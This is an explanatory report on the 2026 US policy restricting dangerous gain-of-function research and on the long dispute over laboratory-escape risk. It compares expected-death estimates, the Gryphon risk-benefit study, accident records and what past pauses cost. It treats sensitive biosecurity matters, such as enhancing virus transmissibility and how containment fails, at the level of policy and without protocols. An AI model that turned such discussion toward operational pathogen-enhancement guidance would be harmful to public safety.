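The outcomes alone would cover a lot of routine microbiology. For example, growing bacteria in the presence of an antibiotic to see how resistance arises achieves one of them. The policy's requirement of "significant negative societal consequences" narrows the scope. The United States Government explains this phrase as an event with substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Trade losses in an important farm commodity could count. Smaller effects can add up across sectors, including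 tourism and hunting, and there is no threshold in deaths or dollars.

The consequences can also include an information hazard, so an experiment could qualify under the test even if nothing ever left the laboratory, as long as someone could do serious damage with the published result.

The policy either prohibits a project or only sends it for review, depending on how likely the outcome is. The "potential" category excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. An experiment that does not aim at the outcome is prohibited only if it carries a "substantial risk" of producing it. The policy does not define "substantial", so the exact line between projects that need review and projects that cannot be funded is unclear. The table shows how the United States Government treats each kind of research.

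| Kind of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Possible if an independent body reviews it and recommends it |
| Any life-science research in a country of concern such as China, or by an institution or individual of concern abroad | Prohibited |
| Other research abroad that could reasonably pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after officials assess the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |
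| Purely computational research | Allowed, unless an entity of concern takes part |

The policy broadly exempts computational work. Researchers may build models and software and even use them to design new forms of biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent and the agent would meet either definition. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will convene a group to monitor the intersection of biology and artificial intelligence, but that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

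One can defend the exemption by arguing that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but it is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of information hazards. A dangerous design is information, and someone other than the designer could build it without applying for a federal grant.

### Duties and penalties

Researchers mostly classify their own projects. Before applying for money, the lead scientist must attest in writing whether the project meets either definition. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and committee prepare a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.

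Such a plan must include changes to the experiment that keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research, along with safeguards such as restricted access and cybersecurity. The United States Government specifies that it "is not a plan on how to allow for" the riskier work, so a laboratory cannot qualify by offering to do the original experiment in a safer building.

These duties continue after the grant arrives. A scientist whose project unexpectedly looks as if it may meet the full definition must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The penalties for breaking the rules go beyond a five-year loss of eligibility:

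- Agencies can revoke money already awarded.
- Failing to recognise and report dangerous research can bring penalties, even without an intent to conceal it.
- One researcher's violation may count as a violation by the whole institution.
- Grant terms must tie compliance to the government's decision to pay, under the law against false claims, which could expose a dishonest applicant to a fraud case.

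Each year, the independent review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work is not risky. A university with hundreds of federal grants may find it sensible to drop unclear cases. According to 虎嗅网, Allen Segal of ASM feared that the reviews, reports and penalties together could drive scientists away from valuable research.

### A prohibition with a footnote

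The policy's phrase "in any circumstance" refers to research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks. Under the policy, this includes dangerous gain-of-function research. But in a footnote to the phrase about negative societal consequences, the United States Government writes that some research will help produce medical countermeasures and that "this potential positive benefit should be weighed" against the harm.

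This can be read strictly or leniently. On the strict reading, officials have already weighed the risks against the benefits for the whole category, so a reviewer only has to decide whether a project fits the definition. On the lenient reading, that weighing is part of the definition, so a project with large enough medical benefits would not count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The footnote's position favours the lenient reading, because the phrase it explains is part of the definition. So does the summary page on which the United States Government describes the banned research as posing the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". The words "in any circumstance" can fit either reading, depending on whether the weighing has already happened.

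The practical difference is large. Suppose a team wants to adapt a bird flu virus to ferrets to test a vaccine. A strict reviewer could cite the policy to refuse the project, because it would change the virus's host range and an escape could fill hospitals. A lenient reviewer could cite the same policy to send the project for review, giving weight to the vaccine and judging the risk less than substantial.

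Lipsitch has this sort of uncertainty in mind when he says, in Reardon (2026), *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism carries weight because he wanted stricter rules and had praised the 2024 policy's clarity. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Her claim about motive is difficult to test, and the government denies any intention to impede basic or applied research. Her other objection is stronger. 虎嗅网 quotes her as saying that scientists cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, and that this is why they do it.

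Agency guidance could resolve much of this by defining "substantial risk", giving examples of research that does and does not pose it, and specifying who weighs the benefits and when. Until it does, two funding agencies could treat the same proposal differently.

### What had taken effect by December 2026

The prohibition applied from the start, but the arrangements for reviewing doubtful cases were due later. The 90-day deadline for the independent review body, counted from 20 July 2026, fell on 18 October. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions. Some observers, including Cobb (2026) in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, count from the public release instead, which adds eight days. A later deadline, in mid-January 2027, applies to guidance that departments tailor to their own missions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping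 High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) commits the agency to the 120-day date.

By 5 December both the 90-day and the 120-day deadlines had passed, whichever way they are counted. The latest public evidence suggests NIH was running late again. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* list of rule changes, with entries as late as 16 November, still listed the policy as a future change and advised institutions to watch for guidance. By then NIH had issued guidance on a separate policy, about screening orders for synthetic DNA. There was also no clear public sign that the review body existed, though agencies could have appointed its members without much publicity.

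The end of the 2025 suspension depends on both, so on this evidence it was still in force. NIH says that once the suspension ends, it will process the paused projects under the new policy, which does not guarantee that they will restart. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up review committees, and no proposal in the "potential" category can reach a funding agency until the institution has its procedures ready. The independent body should then take no more than 90 days where practicable. If a university and the independent body each used all the time allowed, a decision would come in mid-April 2027 at the earliest.

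Officials can ask for a 30-day review in a declared public health or agricultural emergency, or when the research is critical to national security, provided the likely benefits exceed the risks. Most of the paused tuberculosis projects would be unlikely to qualify. Huxiu reports that NIH kept all 40 projects from the July 2025 list on hold after the new policy came out, and had meanwhile paused several more.

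## How likely is a serious accident?

The case for a pause depends on the claim that existing containment is not reliable enough. Epidemiologists have tried to test that claim by multiplying three quantities:

*expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance that a worker becomes infected × chance that the infection spreads widely × deaths that would follow*

A laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year. The expected toll is the average number of deaths over many such years, nearly all of which would have none. For example, a laboratory with a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 20 million people has an expected toll of 20 deaths a year.

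### Thousands of expected deaths, or almost none

In December 2014, two months into the US funding pause, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) applied the formula to influenza viruses altered to be both deadly and easily spread. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a health security expert at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, both supported the pause. They offered the calculation as an illustration for others to challenge.

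One estimate of the chance of infection comes from reports to CDC about select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that US law regulates most strictly. Laboratories at biosafety level 3 reported four infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. The rate was higher in the level 3 laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, where workers caught three infections in 634,500 hours, or about one per 100 years of full-time work.

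They used 5% to 60% for the chance of wide spread, the range from simple epidemic models. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) had used a more detailed simulation and put the chance at roughly 10% to 20%. Multiplying 0.2% by the 5% to 60% range gives about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year.

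The death toll depends on how many people catch the virus and what share of them die. Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about 7 billion when Lipsitch and Inglesby made their estimate. They let the fatality rate range from 1%, for a greatly weakened virus, to 60%, roughly the share of people with confirmed H5N1 infections who had died. They reported a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because their inputs give about 17 million. Their final result, 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, also requires a lower figure of about that size.

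A month later, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier redid the calculation for his own laboratory in Rotterdam. He argued that historical averages did not reflect its precautions. His staff handled the viruses only through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, and worked in pairs when they handled animals. The staff were vaccinated against H5N1, and after any possible exposure they took antiviral drugs and then went into quarantine.

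None of the infections reported to CDC involved a virus, so Fouchier began with a rate below one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He assumed that the equipment, training and working practices made an infection at least ten times less likely, then allowed for a vaccine that works 65% of the time and drugs that work 80% of the time. For a staff of ten, he estimated less than one infection in a million years.

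He started from the same 5% to 60% chance of wide spread. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would cut the worker's contacts from about 100 people to at most one, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets, not people. He concluded that an infection with onward spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

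Fouchier also thought the death tolls were unrealistic. A ferret-adapted virus would probably spread less well among people, and the true fatality rate of H5N1 could be far below 60%, since people with mild infections seldom get tested. But he didn't estimate a death toll himself.

### Where the gap comes from

The two estimates of the chance of spread beyond the laboratory differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks that factor into its parts.

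| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past infections | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | Under 1 in 70,000 worker-years, staff of 10 | 14 |
| Equipment, training, working practices | No adjustment | Assumed tenfold reduction | 10 |
| Vaccination | No adjustment | 65% effective | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80% effective | 5 |
| Less virus given off by the worker | No adjustment | Assumed hundredfold reduction | 100 |
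| Quarantine | No adjustment | Hundredfold reduction | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | No adjustment | Assumed twofold reduction | 2 |

Fouchier's estimate of 33 billion years includes three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, that together multiply it by 100,000. Without them, it would be 330,000 years. He had no measurements of how well the precautions behind these numbers worked in his laboratory, and he wrote that exact figures for individual measures did not exist.

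Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to nearly every row of Fouchier's calculation. If nobody has seen an event in a given number of laboratory-years, the usual statistical upper limit on its rate is three divided by that number, but Fouchier used one divided by it. He also left bacterial infections out of his count but kept the years that laboratories spent working on bacteria. His adjustments for vaccines and drugs partly counted the same protection twice, since many of the workers in the historical data already had vaccines and prompt treatment. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated from clinical studies that vaccination and drugs together would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

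Their most damaging objection is that most of the later protections work only if somebody notices the exposure. Suppose one infected worker in twenty goes home without knowing they were exposed. Quarantine can then reduce the total risk by a factor of 20 at most, even if it works perfectly for the other nineteen. Multiplying the reductions from drugs and quarantine overstates the protection, because a single unnoticed exposure can defeat both.

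In CDC's anthrax and bird flu accidents, and in one with Ebola virus in December 2014, staff sent out material without realising it was dangerous. Vaccinating and training the sending laboratory's staff does little to protect the people who open the package.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also noticed that the argument about ferrets had changed. In 2011 Fouchier had called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the experiments were meant to show what bird flu might do in people. If ferrets are a poor guide to people, the virus is less dangerous, but the research is also less useful.

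They ended with a warning, taken from work by the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues, that when a calculation gives a very small probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be much larger. If there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's reasoning fails and the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures is right, that alone implies a one-in-10-million chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, over 3,000 times Fouchier's highest estimate. If the pandemic killed 17 million people, the expected toll would be nearly two deaths per laboratory-year.

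In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (April 2015), Fouchier accepted three of the objections: that his factor of ten needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird flu viruses under study, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory. He still thought the risk negligible and pointed out that only a handful of laboratories did this work, all with rigorous precautions.

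Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years is not a believable estimate of the risk. But he was right that a laboratory with airtight cabinets and a vaccinated staff should be safer than the average one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had agreed in their first paper that their numbers might be too high for this reason. For a laboratory like his, the risk is probably below their range but very far above his estimate.

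### What the accident record shows

Laboratory infections happen regularly, and most go no further than the worker. Stuart Blacksell, a biosafety researcher, and colleagues reviewed reports from around the world for 2000 to 2021. According to the summary in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, they found 309 incidents involving 51 pathogens. Eight were fatal, and 69% resulted from procedural errors by staff. Merler and colleagues note that US laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed the worker or spread to anyone else.

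Experience does not seem to reliably protect laboratory workers from infection. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents in which most of the people affected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years.

Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 70 reported leaks that led to outbreaks outside the laboratory. The clearest modern examples involve SARS, which infected one laboratory worker in Singapore, one in Taiwan and four at a single laboratory in Beijing after the natural epidemic ended in mid-2003. The Taiwanese laboratory was biosafety level 4. The Beijing infections, in 2004, spread to relatives and hospital staff and killed one researcher's mother before quarantine stopped the outbreak. These six infections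 mean that Fouchier's starting count of zero viral infections was true only of the American reports he used.

A pathogen can escape from a laboratory without infecting a worker. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth virus, which affects livestock but rarely people, escaped from the Pirbright site in southern England, where a research institute and a vaccine company worked with it. It infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from faulty drains into the soil, and that vehicles had then carried contaminated mud off the site. The standard formula does not cover this kind of accident because it starts with a worker's infection.

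The most important and most disputed influenza incident began in 1977, when an H1N1 strain appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. H1N1 had been absent from people for about twenty years, and the new strain closely resembled viruses from around 1950. A virus that circulates for decades accumulates mutations, so most specialists think this one had been stored in a freezer.

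No one knows how the 1977 influenza virus got out. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* (2021) lists it as a laboratory escape without qualification. Others suspect a vaccine trial that used live virus. Fouchier wrote, "We do not know what happened in 1977," and noted that scientists of the time worked with limited containment and tested both weakened and natural strains on people. Under either explanation, research or vaccine work probably caused a pandemic, which makes it hard to accept his statement that more than a century of influenza research had produced no recorded release. But an accident in a vaccine trial would be little evidence of how often viruses escape from a modern level 3 laboratory.

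Nobody has established how COVID-19 began. In June 2025 a WHO expert group reported that the evidence favoured a natural spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not provided information the group had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of safety at laboratories in Wuhan. US intelligence agencies have disagreed. The CIA said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. Dhawan and colleagues still described the origins as uncertain in January 2026. Proof of a laboratory origin would raise most estimates of the risk considerably, because the 1977 flu pandemic is the only other one on record that research may have caused.

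### Why the rates are unreliable

The accident rates in these calculations are only as accurate as the accident reports they are based on. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (2022) compiled its own list of events and found that no earlier list was complete, partly because those lists drew on case studies that rely on laboratories to report their own accidents.

The number of accidents recorded can depend more on how they are counted than on how many happen. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* cites a search of published reports that found 34 infections in the United States from 2000 to 2009. A survey in Belgium, which has less than a twentieth of the US population, found 94 between 2007 and 2012. The likely reason is that many infections never appear in a journal, since Belgian laboratories are unlikely to be that much more dangerous.

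Some escapes are discovered only through genetic analysis. The *Salmonella* study mentioned above compared bacterial genomes and concluded that a common laboratory strain had escaped several times. Its close relatives turned up in rivers and on vegetables, and still infect people and animals.

Even with perfect reporting, there would be few events to count. The estimate is based on only four infections, so even if chance were the only source of error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the estimate to two and a half times as high. The lack of accidents in the disputed experiments also proves little, because accidents would be rare enough that both sides should expect a clean record. If ten laboratories did such work for ten years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate would imply about a one-in-five chance of any infection, and at most a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic.

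The rates also come from different organisms. Ten of the eleven American infections were bacterial and one was fungal. Workers may spill a tube equally often whatever is in it, but whether the spill infects them depends on the pathogen and the dose. CDC also did not publish laboratory-years separately for each biosafety level, so both calculations divided by a total that included laboratories at levels 2 and 4. That makes the rate for level 3 look lower than it was.

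### The Gryphon assessment

During the 2014 funding pause, the US National Institutes of Health gave Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, a $1.1 million contract to study the benefits of the research and the risks of accidents and deliberate misuse. The December 2015 draft ran to 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

Casagrande led Gryphon's 2016 study, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, which combined three kinds of model to assess accidents. A fault tree listed the combinations of human mistakes and equipment failures that could infect someone. A branching model then simulated how many people each case would infect, and so whether the outbreak would die out or escape local control. Finally, an epidemic model estimated worldwide illness and deaths. Gryphon modeled the same accidents with natural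 and altered strains and compared the results.

Only a small minority of simulated accidents caused a local outbreak, even with the most contagious influenza viruses, and only a minority of those outbreaks became pandemics. For seasonal influenza, the draft's estimates were about a 2% chance that an infected worker would start a local outbreak and about a 20% chance that the outbreak would become a pandemic. The combined chance of a pandemic is 0.4%, less than a twelfth of the lowest figure in the range Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

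The danger was concentrated in a few kinds of experiment. An influenza virus that spread as well as a past pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified. Casagrande reported that every other combination of traits carried less total risk than the natural 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. For bird flu, only better transmission among people raised the risk significantly. This supports a narrow pause much better than one covering gain-of-function research in general.

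Gryphon also concluded that security deserves as much attention as safety. A member of the public secretly infected by a thief would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected worker, whom colleagues can monitor and isolate. Such a deliberate infection would need to happen only once every 50 to 200 years to match the risk from accidents.

Critics on both sides objected to the baseline. According to the minutes of a January 2016 meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB 2016), Inglesby said that the 1918 virus should not be the threshold of acceptable risk. Fouchier complained that the study ignored the extra precautions individual laboratories take. A working group of the board wrote in a draft report (NSABB 2016) that a tenfold increase over a tiny risk may not matter, while a small increase over a large one may matter a great deal. Comparing an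 altered virus with the 1918 strain, one of the worst known, makes the alteration look minor.

NIH asked Gryphon for the absolute risk, but Gryphon could not calculate it and used comparisons instead. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, wrote that the data did not exist. Human error accounted for most of the risk. For example, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet the only direct measurements of human error they found came from a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians, and they borrowed most of their error rates from the aerospace and nuclear industries.

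The draft did include a rough absolute estimate, which *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) examined. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years. It assumed three had gone unrecorded and calculated that the laboratories together might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

Lynn Klotz, an arms-control researcher who wanted to ban work with live bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air, applied Gryphon's numbers to that work:

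- Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.15%.
- Gryphon's model made an infection about 33 times less likely in a SARS laboratory than in a seasonal influenza laboratory, and Klotz assumed the same precautions.
- An infection then had a 0.4% chance of leading to a pandemic.
- A pandemic that infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those infected would cause about 90 million deaths.

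The result is about 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz thought the true figure might be 50 times higher, because one infected worker could start a pandemic without first causing a local outbreak. That correction is probably too large, since it leaves out the step where monitoring and isolating the worker can stop the spread.

The table puts the estimates on one scale, although they concern different viruses and laboratories.

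| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, altered influenza | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 to 1.4 million |
| Gryphon's draft, existing influenza laboratories | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 75,000 | Not given |
| Klotz, altered bird flu with SARS precautions | 1 in 5.6 million | 16 |
| Fouchier, any onward spread from his laboratory | Under 1 in 33 billion | Not given |

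Klotz's estimate is the most informative for deciding whether to pause. It uses a probability more than 500 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest, yet still yields a death toll that he says no ethics board would accept in a study of human volunteers. The estimate assumes that the altered virus would spread among people and kill one in twenty, but nobody knows whether it would do either.

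There is also reason to doubt the 33-fold safety advantage that Gryphon gave SARS laboratories. Workers in SARS laboratories are known to have caught the virus, while Gryphon found no reports of infections in influenza laboratories. The most likely explanation is that SARS infections were easier to detect. A case of SARS after 2003 was alarming and easy to trace, whereas a worker who catches seasonal influenza in the laboratory looks like anyone else with flu. The record of reported infections therefore can't be used to confirm or refute the model's ranking.

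Better data would narrow these ranges, and agencies could collect much of it in ordinary laboratories whether or not the disputed experiments continue. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, modelled on the one in aviation. In 1974 an airline crew narrowly avoided a crash near Washington, but the airline warned only its own pilots. Weeks later, another airline's plane crashed in the same way, killing 92 people. US aviation then set up a no-fault reporting system, and by 2017 the accident rate had fallen to about a third of its early-1970s level, though other safety improvements may explain part of the fall. Ritterson and Casagrande suggested spending $5 million a year, about a tenth of 1% of NIAID's budget, on tracking biological laboratory accidents and studying their causes.

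## What does a pause cost, and when is the cost worth paying?

A pause leads to deaths if the stopped research would have saved lives, so even an exact accident rate would not settle whether to pause. The number of deaths depends on which research stops. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that creating new influenza viruses with pandemic potential offers public health very little, and that safer research could offer more. Many virologists disagreed.

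Gryphon Scientific, which NIH hired during the 2014 funding pause, examined the benefits as well as the risks. Its staff collected the published arguments on both sides, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed researchers. They lacked the data to quantify the benefits, so they described them in words. The table gives the main conclusions Casagrande presented in January 2016, as reported in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016).

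| Kind of work | Gryphon's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Making influenza viruses grow better for vaccine production | Uniquely critical, and the only way to improve production soon |
| Testing how a virus evolves resistance to a drug in development | Uniquely critical for developing the drug and getting it approved |
| Adapting coronaviruses to laboratory animals | Essential for studying the disease and for advanced work on treatments and vaccines |
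| Studying how coronaviruses adapt to new species | Some unique benefits, but other approaches may also serve |
| Making animal influenza viruses more infectious, transmissible or virulent | Helps to assess pandemic risk and choose vaccine strains, but other data contribute more |

The firmest conclusions are in the top three rows, which cover work that worries few people. Inglesby told the same meeting that improving vaccine viruses was logical and beneficial, since the techniques weaken a strain while making it grow better. He complained that counting such work made the disputed experiments look more useful than they are. Kanta Subbarao, an NIH virologist who thought scientists could study most pathogens safely, also listed the work in the top three rows as less concerning. The bottom row includes the ferret experiments, where Gryphon found the greatest danger and a more modest benefit.

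Inglesby also objected that most of the people Gryphon interviewed supported the research or worked for institutions that did. That bias would tend to inflate the reported benefits, which makes the lukewarm conclusion in the bottom row more credible.

### Watching wild viruses for warning signs

Health agencies have used the results of gain-of-function experiments to check wild viruses for worrying genetic changes. Daniel Jernigan, then director of CDC's influenza division, told the NSABB meeting that an inventory of such changes, based partly on those experiments, had been critical in several investigations. These investigations included H5N1 cases in Cambodia, a rapid rise in cases in Egypt, and the first assessment of H7N9, a bird flu that began infecting people in China in 2013.

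Lipsitch and Galvani doubted that surveillance was good enough for such warnings to be useful. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu, involving over 5 million birds. In that time, a major US database received only about 1,400 H5N1 gene sequences, many of them partial. Most were over eight months old when they became public.

*The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014) argues that warnings based on mutations from the ferret experiments are unreliable, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes, which biologists call epistasis. It describes a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that put some of those mutations into a closely related H5N1 virus and did not get the predicted effect. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, virologists worried about a mutation that had made other strains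 more dangerous, but Fouchier's own laboratory found that it did not make the pandemic strain more dangerous.

Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, partly answers this objection. In Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024), he said that the particular mutations matter less than their effects on the virus. Fouchier and Kawaoka found different mutations with similar effects, and the important ones all affected the same surface protein. Researchers now check that protein in each new H5N1 virus and prioritize viruses with such changes for vaccine development. Subbarao cautioned that a known marker often predicts danger, but a virus without one may still be dangerous, so checking for known markers cannot show that a virus is safe.

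H7N9 shows that a warning may achieve little. By 2014 scientists knew that the natural virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which is much stronger evidence than a suspicious gene sequence. Yet most live bird markets in China stayed open, Lipsitch and Galvani noted. The virus had infected nearly 1,600 people and killed about 600 by late 2017, according to Undark, and human cases faded after China began vaccinating chickens that year.

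Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the expected benefits had yet to materialise. That is a little overstated, since CDC was using the results, but none of Jernigan's examples shows that the results stopped an outbreak. Faster sampling and tests on natural strains could probably do more for surveillance at much lower risk.

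### Choosing vaccine strains

Kawaoka argued that ferret studies help officials judge which H5N1 viruses are most likely to cause a pandemic. He also thought the experiments showed that governments should keep stockpiling H5N1 vaccine, which expires and needs replacing. Lipsitch and Galvani replied that the United States had already stockpiled tens of millions of doses.

Kawaoka had a point. A government that listened to the sceptics about H5N1 might have let its stockpile lapse, and the ferret results helped guard against that mistake. But that was a one-time benefit and does not justify repeating the experiment with more viruses.

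Using altered viruses to design the vaccine itself is more doubtful. An experiment covers only a few of the ways a virus could become transmissible, so a vaccine based on its result might not match the strain that eventually emerges. Lipsitch and Galvani preferred investing in universal influenza vaccines, which would protect against many strains and were then in early trials. Inglesby wanted vaccine companies to say publicly whether they needed the disputed experiments. He said that almost none had commented, and that some had said they did not need them.

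### Developing drugs

The best case for gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, is that it helps develop treatments. To test a treatment, researchers usually need an animal that gets sick in roughly the way people do, so they adapt human viruses to mice. Developers also need to know how easily a virus can become resistant to a new drug. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* credits such research with helping to identify targets for drugs that work against many viruses.

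Little drug development requires a virus that spreads better among people. Even Lipsitch accepts some gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens. He told Undark that studying how a virus such as SARS-CoV-2, which was already infecting millions, escapes the immune system could be justifiable. A pause on only enhanced transmissibility would leave most drug development alone, but a pause on every change in host range or drug resistance would disrupt much of it.

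### Understanding how viruses work

The ferret experiments answered a disputed scientific question, which was whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall and colleagues argue that no other method could have answered it with certainty. Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia, reports their argument in *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned during the funding pause.

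Lipsitch and Galvani listed several safer ways to study how influenza spreads. Researchers can compare gene sequences, simulate molecules, or experiment with individual virus parts, which cannot infect anyone. They can also study how seasonal viruses evolved from bird viruses, which is safer because people already have some immunity to the seasonal strains. Many of these methods are cheaper, so researchers can test more variants. Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that a full understanding would eventually require whole viruses. Fouchier noted that Gryphon had found "stringent limitations" in the alternatives when researchers used them alone.

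Much of this disagreement is about what a substitute has to do. Under HHS's 2013 funding rules for H5N1 research, a substitute had to be a safer way to address the same scientific question. The ferret experiments were almost impossible to replace by that test, because no study of viral parts can show whether a whole virus spreads between animals. Lipsitch and Galvani asked instead whether safer research could bring the same benefit to public health. A universal vaccine could do that without showing whether the virus spreads between ferrets. Evans (2018) similarly criticizes the later US rules in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, arguing that different experiments can serve the same values.

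The public-health test is the better one for research that scientists defend as a way to save lives. Basic knowledge often turns out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw, as defenders can argue, but this is equally true of the safer research that the same money could support.

### What past pauses stopped

Nobody seems to have measured how past pauses affected public health, and the record consists mostly of projects and delays. Subbarao told the NSABB meeting that Gryphon had not examined how the voluntary moratorium and the funding pause affected US research on influenza and coronaviruses.

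The clearest loss in 2014 was the work on adapting MERS to mice, though NIH's exemptions limited the damage. Gryphon later called this kind of animal model essential. Risk reviews can delay research even without a formal pause. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, told Undark that colleagues studying coronaviruses or influenza had stopped work for up to six months while they waited for a review. Six months is a long time for a graduate student who needs results to finish a degree.

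The 2025 suspension did more harm to research that had little to do with pandemics. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the roughly 40 that NIH suspended. Officials had flagged 12 of them under the outcome that covers resistance to treatment. Most of the studies looked for genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it.

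Careless reading of the definition does not fully explain the list. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Matthew Memoli, NIH's deputy director, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers had considered safe. He also flagged 172 other awards for possible suspension.

Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the suspended studies would together have led to treatments that prevented 1% of those deaths. Each year of delay would mean 13,000 more deaths. The true figure could be far lower, since most basic research never leads to a treatment. But the suspension offered little benefit to offset even a small loss, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so an escape would be very unlikely to start a pandemic.

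### Would better facilities and training be enough?

ASM (2026) says it supports robust oversight of pathogen research, but objects that the new US policy combines broad definitions with heavy penalties and that the line between "dangerous" and "potential dangerous" research is ambiguous. Segal's proposal to invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting research would avoid most of the losses described above. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, made a related complaint in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asking what specific gap in the existing safeguards a new oversight committee would fill.

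Some evidence supports Segal's approach. Gryphon concluded that moving work on altered seasonal influenza from biosafety level 2 to level 3 might cancel out the added danger, mostly because workers at level 3 have better respiratory protection. For pathogens that spread slowly or that doctors can treat, good facilities and training are probably enough.

Certification and better training are less convincing safeguards for a virus that could start a pandemic after one escape. Fouchier had argued that the laboratories in China and elsewhere that leaked pathogens did not meet the necessary standards, but Lipsitch and Galvani pointed out that those laboratories were certified at biosafety level 3 or 4. If Fouchier was right, certification did not guarantee that a laboratory met the standards. Better training also cannot eliminate the risk, and what remains may still be large. Lipsitch and Inglesby's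 lowest estimate was 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, so a tenfold reduction would still leave 200.

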